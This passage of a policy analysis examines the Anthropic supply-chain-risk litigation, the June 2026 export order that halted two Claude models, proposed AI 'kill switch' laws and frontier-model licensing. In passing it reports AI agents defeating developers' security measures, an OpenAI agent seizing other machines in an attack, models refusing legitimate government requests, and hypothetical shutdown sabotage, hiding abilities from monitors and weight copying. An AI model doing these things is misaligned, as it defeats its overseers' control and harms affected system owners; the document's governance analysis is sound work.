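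Both incidents look like weaker evidence in the California record. In the first, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the company took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The incidents show that a model can refuse a legitimate government request, which is a real concern in a weapon system, but they are weak evidence that Claude Gov would do so in combat.

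The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. It held that a chance to respond after the exclusion was enough when the government had to act quickly. On speech, it found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the exclusion, because the department had tolerated that advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term.

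Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. In her dissent she argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, sabotage and malicious interference, and so covers only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat.

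The majority has a serious argument from the wording, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary". But almost every software company arranges or controls how its product works. National Law Review points out that a supplier that can suspend a service for non-payment, or simply send out updates, could now count as a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would qualify if it refused to send staff unprotected into a war zone. Law firms that advise contractors have reason to stress such dangers. The secretary must also still find that exclusion is necessary, but that safeguard is weak if a court accepts a wish to end all dealings with the supplier as sufficient reason.

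The courts may have disagreed about retaliation partly because they were judging different measures. Lin was judging all three, including a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors. A contract dispute does not easily explain why a housing agency should stop using Claude, or why a contractor should stop buying it for civilian work. The D.C. Circuit was judging only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which a buyer might want after failed negotiations even without hostility. Still, the same officials acted within the same week, so a finding that speech played no part in the narrower measure is hard to accept.

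### What remains pending

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. The company contests the meaning of "manipulate" and argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice procedures and that the decision conflicts with the circuit's own due process precedents. Lin had relied on one of these precedents, an August ruling on Hesai, a firm the government had labelled a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit held in that ruling that officials must normally give notice and disclose their unclassified evidence before applying such a label.

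Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this request has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California judgment. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending then.

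Meanwhile the exclusion remains in force, though its scope is unclear. According to Steptoe, the department must post a formal order on the government's contracting database to apply the exclusion broadly, and it had not done so by 19 October. The standard contract clause forbids Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor can't easily tell whether that covers a payroll program that uses Claude, and some may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

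### The case for the state

Unlike elected leaders and the officers under them, a software supplier is not accountable for military operations. If a company can decide during a war which missions its product will support, it makes life-and-death decisions without a public mandate. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits. The delay from such a call could lead to deaths in an air defence emergency, even if the company always said yes.

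A commander can read a contract's limits before an operation, but limits that a developer trains into a model are harder to plan around because nobody can list every request that a large model might refuse. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could quietly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future version, whatever its contract said. Testing reduces the risk of unexpected behavior but doesn't eliminate it, because no test covers every situation.

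The problem grows with the number of suppliers. Suppose one developer forbids autonomous weapons, another forbids offensive cyber operations and a third forbids work on nuclear targeting. A military system that combined their models would be subject to all three limits, and any of the companies could disable part of it by changing its policy. A contract term allowing "all lawful uses" gives the department one rule for every model. It also leaves disputed moral questions to Congress and the courts, so opponents of a policy can at least vote or sue.

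These arguments justify refusing to buy Claude, a point Anthropic never disputed. To justify the designation, the state must also show that ordinary procurement could not protect it. The department argued that cancelling its own contracts would still leave Claude in other contractors' products. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this concern and that ordinary procurement rules appear to have ways of dealing with subcontractors.

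### The case for the firm

Developers know their models' failures better than their customers do. Anthropic told the department that it based its limits on its knowledge of the "edge cases, and failure modes" of particular models. A buyer benefits when a supplier says a product is not ready for some use, but a supplier who expects punishment for saying so has a reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also discourages safeguards, because the evidence against Anthropic included its ability to enforce its limits through training. By that reasoning, a developer whose model reliably refuses looks more threatening than one that writes a limit into a contract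 but cannot enforce it. Companies that want military customers may therefore weaken their safeguards, including those that would protect the military from its own users' mistakes.

Punishing one company can also silence others. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations for government contractors feared that contractors could be treated the same way, without findings or process. The D.C. Circuit doubted that Anthropic had suffered much harm, because its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. But Lin had blocked most of the measures within a month, and a smaller developer might not have survived until the first hearing.

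A usage policy also gives a developer less control than a veto would. Anthropic could not technically enforce its policy on the department's systems or see whether officials were complying. The state has a much stronger case against hidden limits than against open ones, because a buyer can plan around an open limit or go to another supplier. The better remedy for hidden limits is to require developers to disclose what they have trained a model to refuse, and to test for undisclosed refusals. Excluding a company that announced its limits gives other developers a reason to hide theirs.

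### What other developers accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Department of War. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memorandum published by The Information, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. His account of the terms is not neutral, because he was describing a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the customer.

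Under Hegseth's January instruction, any developer that sells AI services to the department is supposed to accept "any lawful use", whatever technical safeguards it adds. Hegseth also told Amodei that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's objections. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

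### Four ways to set the terms

The arrangement that broke down relied on limits written into each contract. Such limits can fit a particular model, and the two sides can revise them as the model improves, which suits limits based on reliability. But they vary between developers and depend on which side needs the other more. They are also hard to enforce when the developer cannot see how the military uses its model. A better contract would let a named military officer authorise an emergency exception without first calling the developer, and report it afterwards. It would also list the tasks that the model has been trained to refuse.

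If Congress wrote the limits into a statute, they would bind the department and every supplier. This would answer the state's complaint about unelected executives, and developers would no longer have to defend a public principle alone. An "all lawful uses" clause would even help, because a new statutory prohibition would immediately change what every contract with that clause allows. Surveillance is better suited to a statute than autonomous weapons are, since Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law had a gap. A statutory rule on autonomous weapons could go out of date as models improve, unless Congress set a standard of reliability instead of a ban. Legislation would take time, and Congress might choose weaker limits than a developer wants, or none. Secret programmes would also make violations hard to detect.

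A department that can switch between several suppliers is harmed less when one refuses a use, and has less reason to punish the refusal. Switching is already practical in some work, as when one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a rival model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. But the department gave itself six months to remove Claude and kept negotiating after the designation, which suggests that replacement in classified work is slow. Keeping a second model tested and ready also costs money. Competition protects the department more than it protects developers' limits on use, because a department that can always find a supplier willing to drop those limits never has to accept them.

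Under the fourth design, the developer guarantees to keep the service running for a fixed period after either side ends the contract, and the government agrees to give the developer the same notice before cutting it off. This addresses the fear Fried identified, that a supplier would suspend its service in a crisis. In 2026 the two sides were close to this arrangement without a formal agreement, since Amodei had offered to help with a transition and Hegseth wanted up to six months of continued service. The guarantee is technically simple where the model is installed on government systems, because an installed copy of Claude keeps working without Anthropic. A model that runs on the developer's computers would need a firmer promise. The contract must settle in advance which terms apply during the notice period. The old limits should normally continue, because otherwise the developer would have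 to support the use it refused.

The designs work best together. A statute can settle the questions of principle, contracts can deal with the weaknesses of particular models, and a notice period gives the department time to bring in a second supplier. But they offer a developer little protection as long as FASCSA, as the D.C. Circuit reads it, lets a secretary treat an openly stated contractual limit as a security threat. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence of concealment or hostile intent before the government excludes a domestic supplier, while preserving the department's right to buy from someone else.

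## Who should be able to stop a dangerous model, and how?

A supplier excluded from military work can still sell its models to everyone else. To take a model away from all its users, a government needs an emergency stop order, which requires the model to be shut down or withdrawn at once because of imminent danger. In June 2026 the United States had no law written for that purpose, but the Commerce Department used an export law to stop two of Anthropic's models.

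### The export letter of June 2026

Under American export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even if both people are in the same office in California. The Bureau of Industry and Security usually sets these controls in published rules, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic. It required the company to get a licence before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 or giving any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

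Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreigners on short notice, and it disabled the models for everyone. An online service may have a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves nationality. When a business builds a model into its own software, the developer may know nothing about the people who use it. Any wrong guess about nationality could have broken export law, so disabling the models for everyone was the safe course.

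The letter followed Amazon's reported warning that users could get around the models' safeguards to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, would not confirm this at a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's testing centre, CAISI.

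Anthropic objected to the procedure. It agreed that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but said it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It argued that the letter did not meet that standard.

The letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, thinks the models' reported abilities give the risk finding a factual basis. It has doubts about the rest:

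- The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- Most customers use a model over the internet and never receive a copy. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau took the view that such remote access is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now.
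- The provision on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from all of them, including allies.

The department relaxed the order in stages. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The letter did not deal with Fable 5. Anthropic accepted this narrower release and confirmed that the first users would be US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, though S&P Global calls the negotiated outcome a partial reversal. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had meanwhile sued to have the order struck down for exceeding the department's legal authority, and the suit was still pending at the end of June.

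Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Commerce therefore needed less agreement from other departments to stop two models worldwide than to license one to a single foreign customer. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies.

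### A staged release at the government's request

OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, without a public order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that it had shown the government the model's abilities before launch. It said it would first release the model, at the government's request, to a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Mayer Brown quotes the developer, without naming it, as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks.

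A staged release does much less damage than a shutdown, because nobody has yet built a business on the model. It also gives defenders time to use the model before attackers can. But OpenAI received the request within two weeks of seeing what had happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the voluntary path in Executive Order 14409. That gives a developer good reason to treat a request as an order, but because it is only a request, the developer has no decision to challenge in court.

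### An off-switch in another country

For customers abroad, the June order meant that a foreign government could cut off a model they relied on. A bank in Frankfurt that had built Fable 5 into its software would have lost access without doing anything wrong, and its own government could not have overruled the decision. When access to Mythos 5 returned, it went first to American organisations, although European power companies face many of the same hackers. The episode gives some support to Segal's warning that foreign partners may stop trusting American technology.

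European customers have only partial remedies. A notice period in the contract does not help, because Anthropic has to obey an export order whatever it has promised its customers. A second American supplier helps unless Washington stops both. A company can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own computers. The company then no longer depends on Washington, but an emergency order could not stop the model even if everyone agreed the order was justified. Using a stop power carelessly could therefore push customers towards such models.

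### California's proposed procedure

California planned ahead for stopping dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" in 2024 but revived the idea in September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and agents that defeated their developers' security measures.

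The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The governor's office published a summary in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives more detail on the emergency procedure:

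1. Large developers prepare shutdown plans before anything goes wrong, and independent bodies check them.
2. When a danger appears, the developer has the first duty to contain it.
3. If the developer cannot or will not do so, state officials may order a stop. They need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
4. The order takes effect immediately. The developer can challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but must obey in the meantime.
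5. Officials must use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
6. They must lift the order once the imminent danger has passed.
7. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates, identifies lessons and updates its safety guidance.

State law already defines part of the trigger. According to CalMatters, a catastrophic risk involves a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. This definition specifies how severe the event must be, but not how likely or how imminent. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for corporate risk managers, argues more broadly that "emergency" is a standard of judgement, not a measurement. Some reliance on judgement is unavoidable because nobody can list every dangerous thing a future model might do, but the state could still publish examples of evidence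 that would and would not justify an order.

Under the report's proposals, developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state would see the independent evaluators' findings without redactions. Officials would then have firmer evidence to act on than a call from a competitor.

The governor's summary gives the shutdown power to "the state", without naming an official. This is a serious gap, because in an emergency two agencies could each wait for the other to act. The legislation should name one decision-maker and a deputy. It should also move the inquiry from the Office of Emergency Services to an outside panel, which would be better placed to find that the state had made a mistake. The office helped to prepare the report and belongs to the same administration that would issue the order.

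### The bills in Sacramento and Washington

California's recommendations have no legal force. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. He also planned an executive order for the following week to let state agencies begin preparing (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

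His deadline was unrealistic because the new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. The legislative expert Chris Micheli told KALW in *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that he therefore expected the subject to wait for Becerra. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

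Even a quick vote might not produce a quick power. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, Rob Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for the plan, describes two faster routes:

- An urgency measure takes effect on the day the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than that, though they would need almost complete unity on a strict bill.
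- A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority. Wiblin says it takes effect about three months after the session ends, whereas Wolffe reports that it could do so immediately.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for the bill, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). He said that AI companies had no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their own systems.

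The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order through the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the events that would allow an order include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from monitoring systems or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour by an AI system that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify.

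These triggers are easier to check than California's because most of them describe something a model has done. They may be too easy to meet. A model can sabotage a shutdown instruction in a laboratory test that endangers nobody, and a hostile secretary could use that result as a pretext. The bill protects against this mainly by requiring a proportionate response, so officials could begin by restricting access or disabling one function.

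The bill's coverage, by contrast, may be too narrow. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, that the company offers to outside users, and that earn the company at least $500 million a year. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, was an unreleased OpenAI model with no customers, so the bill would not cover it on a narrow reading.

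Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a company could pay up to $2 million a day for breaking the law, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, may overtake it. That proposal includes a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

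### What it takes to shut a model down

A kill switch for a frontier model has to be a series of steps rather than a single button, because the model runs as many copies at once on thousands of chips in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. To stop it, the developer needs an up-to-date list of where every copy is and the power to reach each one. It then has to refuse new requests, end the sessions already running and withdraw the login credentials that the model's agents use. If the danger arises in training or internal testing, the developer must stop that work too.

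California's report calls for the shutdown procedure to be coordinated with cloud providers and regularly tested by independent parties, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language account, *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The federal bill would also require the model's weights and operating records to be kept so that investigators can later work out what happened. The developer would keep control of the shutdown. Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers, but could inspect them afterwards to check that the company had obeyed.

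Keeping the shutdown switch out of government hands is safer, because a government switch would be a target for spies and saboteurs. An attacker who took control of it could cut off every hospital or bank that used the model. Developers' own controls carry the same risk on a smaller scale, so California's plan would have testers look for ways outsiders could reach them. The testers would also check whether the model could resist a shutdown or copy its weights to another computer beforehand.

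Turning off a model does not undo what it has already done. An agent that has gained control of other machines, as an OpenAI agent did at Hugging Face, could leave behind a program that keeps running after every copy of the model has stopped. A full response must include the owners of the affected machines, who need to know quickly that they have been attacked.

Developers cannot control some copies of their models even when everyone cooperates, as with the Claude models installed on the Department of War's systems. Open weights are much harder to control because anyone may have downloaded them, and thieves who steal weights will not obey an order. Al Bayan reports that the California authors acknowledge how hard it is to disable models already running on independent outside servers. The state can still order cloud companies to stop hosting a known copy and websites to remove the download,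 but it cannot recall a file from a private computer, so the last reliable chance to intervene is before an open-weight model is published.

A stop order covers only the model it names. Attackers and honest customers can both switch to a competitor's model if it has similar abilities. If officials order a stop because of a weakness that other models may share, such as a method of getting around safeguards, they should immediately check whether other companies' models have it too.

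### The June order and the California design compared

| Step | June 2026 order | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export law, applied to an AI model for the first time | A new statute, which the legislature has yet to pass |
| Trigger | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no published threshold | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control, if the developer cannot or will not act |
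| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary | State officials |
| Evidence | A government risk assessment | Compelling evidence, supported by incident reports and independent evaluations |
| Measure | A licence requirement for all foreigners, which led to a worldwide shutdown | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Court review | A lawsuit by a customer | An immediate right of challenge, with the order in force meanwhile |
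| End of the order | Negotiation over 18 days | A duty to lift it once the imminent danger has passed |
| Inquiry afterwards | Questions at a congressional budget hearing | An investigation by the Office of Emergency Services |

The June order's one great merit was that it worked. The department had a named official with a legal tool, and Anthropic obeyed. This is good evidence that the American government can stop a hosted model when the developer cooperates, but not that it could do so if the developer refused or the model resisted.

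Under California's procedure, the same events would probably have gone differently. Officials would have had to show that a catastrophe was imminent and give Anthropic a chance to close the gap itself. A known way around a model's safeguards shows only that an attacker could misuse the model, not that an attack is imminent. If Anthropic could not close the gap, officials would have had to consider disabling the models' cyber functions or suspending suspicious accounts before withdrawing the models. A total withdrawal might still have been the least restrictive measure if the method unlocked everything and nobody could block it, but the state would have had to defend that claim before a judge.

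The departments also have different incentives to end the two orders. In June, every additional day increased the pressure on Anthropic to accept whatever terms Commerce wanted, and no rule obliged the department to restore access. California's duty to lift the order removes some of that leverage, and a deadline would strengthen that duty. A federal restraining order granted without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. An emergency stop order could lapse in the same way unless a court renewed it. With that limit, the June order would have ended by 26 June, or Commerce would have had to explain to a judge why the danger continued.

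### Mistakes, misuse and the people who depend on a model

Officials will sometimes stop a harmless model and interrupt service for some days, but waiting too long to stop a dangerous one could cause many deaths. This is the main reason to let an order take effect before a court has reviewed it. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about Anthropic's exclusion from military supply chains. But the argument only holds if mistaken orders are short and narrow. An emergency does not justify letting the state shut down a company's main product for months before any hearing.

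Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill switch law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, because OpenAI took more than a week to learn that the agents were its own, and no official could have ordered a stop before then. Once OpenAI knew, it moved to contain the agents itself. A stop power is more useful when a developer knows about a danger and keeps going, perhaps because stopping would mean losing revenue or its lead over a competitor.

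Thierer also expects a mandatory standard to become a "false baseline of safety" that companies meet and never exceed. This fear is reasonable for detailed technical rules but less convincing for a duty to be able to shut a model down, since a developer that can't do so now would have to improve.

Political misuse is harder to rule out. The June letter reached Anthropic three months after the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk, while the two were still in court. Nothing in Kessler's testimony suggests that the two matters were connected, but with no published threshold and no outside agency involved, Anthropic had no way to check. State officials have political motives too. CalMatters notes that Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and a governor might gain votes by shutting down an unpopular company's model. Requiring an independent evaluator to confirm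 the evidence, within hours if necessary, would make an invented emergency much harder to sustain.

An order to stop a model can harm people who rely on it, even when the order is right. A security team may lose the tool it was using to find flaws in its own network just as attackers are looking for them. Commerce implicitly recognised this on 26 June, when it restored Mythos 5 first to organisations that defend critical infrastructure. The federal bill addresses the problem in advance by letting officials require a developer to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Hospitals and similar users also need a tested way to work without the model, as they do for a power cut.

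### One government acting for the world

Both the June order and California's proposal let one government decide for people who did not elect it. According to Newsom's September order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. If the state ordered one of them to shut down a model completely, users in Texas and Japan would lose it too. The state could limit its order to users in California, but a model that has escaped human control would be just as dangerous to Californians running in Nevada.

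Wiblin thinks California is the right government to act because Congress would have to overcome a presidential veto, and because developers cannot move all their researchers out of the state within months. He also thinks a California law could cover companies that do business in the state but are based elsewhere. These arguments concern who can act soon and do not show that California should have the final say. He expects companies to challenge the law in court on the grounds that it reaches beyond the state's borders, restricts free speech and denies them due process.

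Other governments could be consulted without having a veto. An order could take effect at once. California could then notify Washington and the countries with many affected users, share the evidence it can safely disclose, and invite their objections before a court decides whether to extend the order. Foreign customers should also be able to challenge the order themselves, because a developer that needs the state's goodwill may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June, while its customers lose their service.

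A conflict with Washington would be more difficult. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says it would set minimum protections that states could strengthen, but Congress has not passed it. If California ordered a developer to stop a model that the federal government was using in a military operation, a court would probably protect the federal use. But the company might have to choose between contradictory state and federal orders before any judge ruled.

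## Should frontier developers or their models need a licence?

A licensing rule requires a company to get an official's permission before it trains, releases or exports a model, whereas a stop order comes after people have begun to rely on the model. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof from the state, which must show that a model is dangerous to issue a stop order, to the company, which must show that its model is safe enough to get a licence.

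### What a licence can cover

A government can attach a licence to the company, the training run, the release or the export.

| What needs permission | What the licence catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Poor security, unsafe internal use and every model the company makes | A dangerous model from a firm too small or too new to need a licence |
| The training run | Dangers that arise before release, including theft of the model | Abilities that nobody predicted, or that a developer adds later with little computing power |
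| The release | Abilities that testers can measure in a finished model | Internal use, and accidents during testing |
| The export | Access by foreign customers and governments | Attackers at home, and copies already abroad |

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) further divides release into publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, and selling access over the internet. It also describes three American regulators that Congress could copy. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then its production. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from laboratory research through monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues separate permits to build and operate a reactor.

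The nuclear arrangement fits frontier AI best, since a model can do harm before it has any customers. A licence required only for release would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. In an outline for legislation on 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor.

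An official who licenses a training run has no finished model to test, so the usual substitute is the amount of computation the run will use. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations until a federal review process exists. A developer can calculate the amount of computation in advance, which makes it a very predictable trigger for regulation. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods can produce the same ability with less computation.

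### The parts of a licensing system

Whatever it covers, a licensing law has to settle eight matters:

- **Threshold.** The law must identify who has to apply, by computing power, tested abilities, or the company's revenue.
- **Criteria.** "Safe" is too vague to test. A usable criterion might limit how often a model, with its safeguards on, can break out of a standard browser.
- **Evidence.** The developer, the state or an outside body can run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes independent audits before release, according to National Law Review.
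- **Deadline.** The law must also decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval could release a dangerous model, while automatic refusal would reward delay.
- **Conditions.** A regulator could approve a model but restrict its cyber functions to known defenders for some months.
- **Renewal.** A developer can improve a model greatly without giving it a new name, so a major change should prompt a new review.
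- **Revocation.** Due process protects things to which a person is legally entitled. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to, and from when.
- **Appeal.** A court needs the power to correct a mistake while the model still has commercial value.

Mark and Scher think ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, which makes the deadline for a licensing decision unusually important. Waiting a year for a lawful refusal can damage a developer as much as being refused unlawfully.

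### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 contains several of these parts but does not create a licence. Section 3, as the Federal Register prints it, gave three departments 60 days to design a procedure with the following steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold.
2. The NSA Director determines whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The Director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
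3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select trusted partners for early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The framework is voluntary. Its text describes what developers "would be able to" do and contains no penalty for declining. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, makes this clear in most of its analysis but at one point wrongly refers to "the requirement that developers provide government access". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says more accurately that the order asks companies to participate, and warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers refuse.

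Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause only prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence; section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department's export letter to Anthropic ten days later was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the order, but it did not contradict section 3(c), because the department relied on export law.

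The 30-day limit also applies only to the government's access before trusted partners receive the model. The order sets no deadline for the NSA Director's determination or for moving from trusted partners to the public, so a developer cannot tell how long the whole process might take. The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials object to what they find in those 30 days, since it gives them no power to approve or refuse a release.

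Its scope is narrow too. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had weak cyber skills would fall outside the definition.

### The unpublished framework of August

The White House said it finished the framework on time, and on 4 August officials discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The officials declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that no participant had publicly described a final agreement.

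Outsiders know about the framework from leaks. According to Nolan, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It appears to leave out open-weight models. Officials want to receive a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and a mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees may have limited access to it.

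That last provision could reduce the danger from internal use, which the executive order does not address. It would also make the review more burdensome for the developer, whose engineers might lose access to their best tool for up to a month.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking which agencies would make decisions, how they would classify models as risks, and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a secret annex if necessary. Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and that outsiders did not know whether it let developers share models with foreign governments.

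### Why critics call it licensing

Conner's main argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is that several steps together created a licence, though no single step did. The government forced Anthropic's models off the market on 12 June. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner thinks any developer that now receives a government request will remember what happened to Anthropic.

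People with quite different politics agree that the US now has a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the executive order an involuntary preapproval system when Trump signed it. By 26 June it was complaining that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Three days later, the journalist Timothy B. Lee published *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute criticised a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

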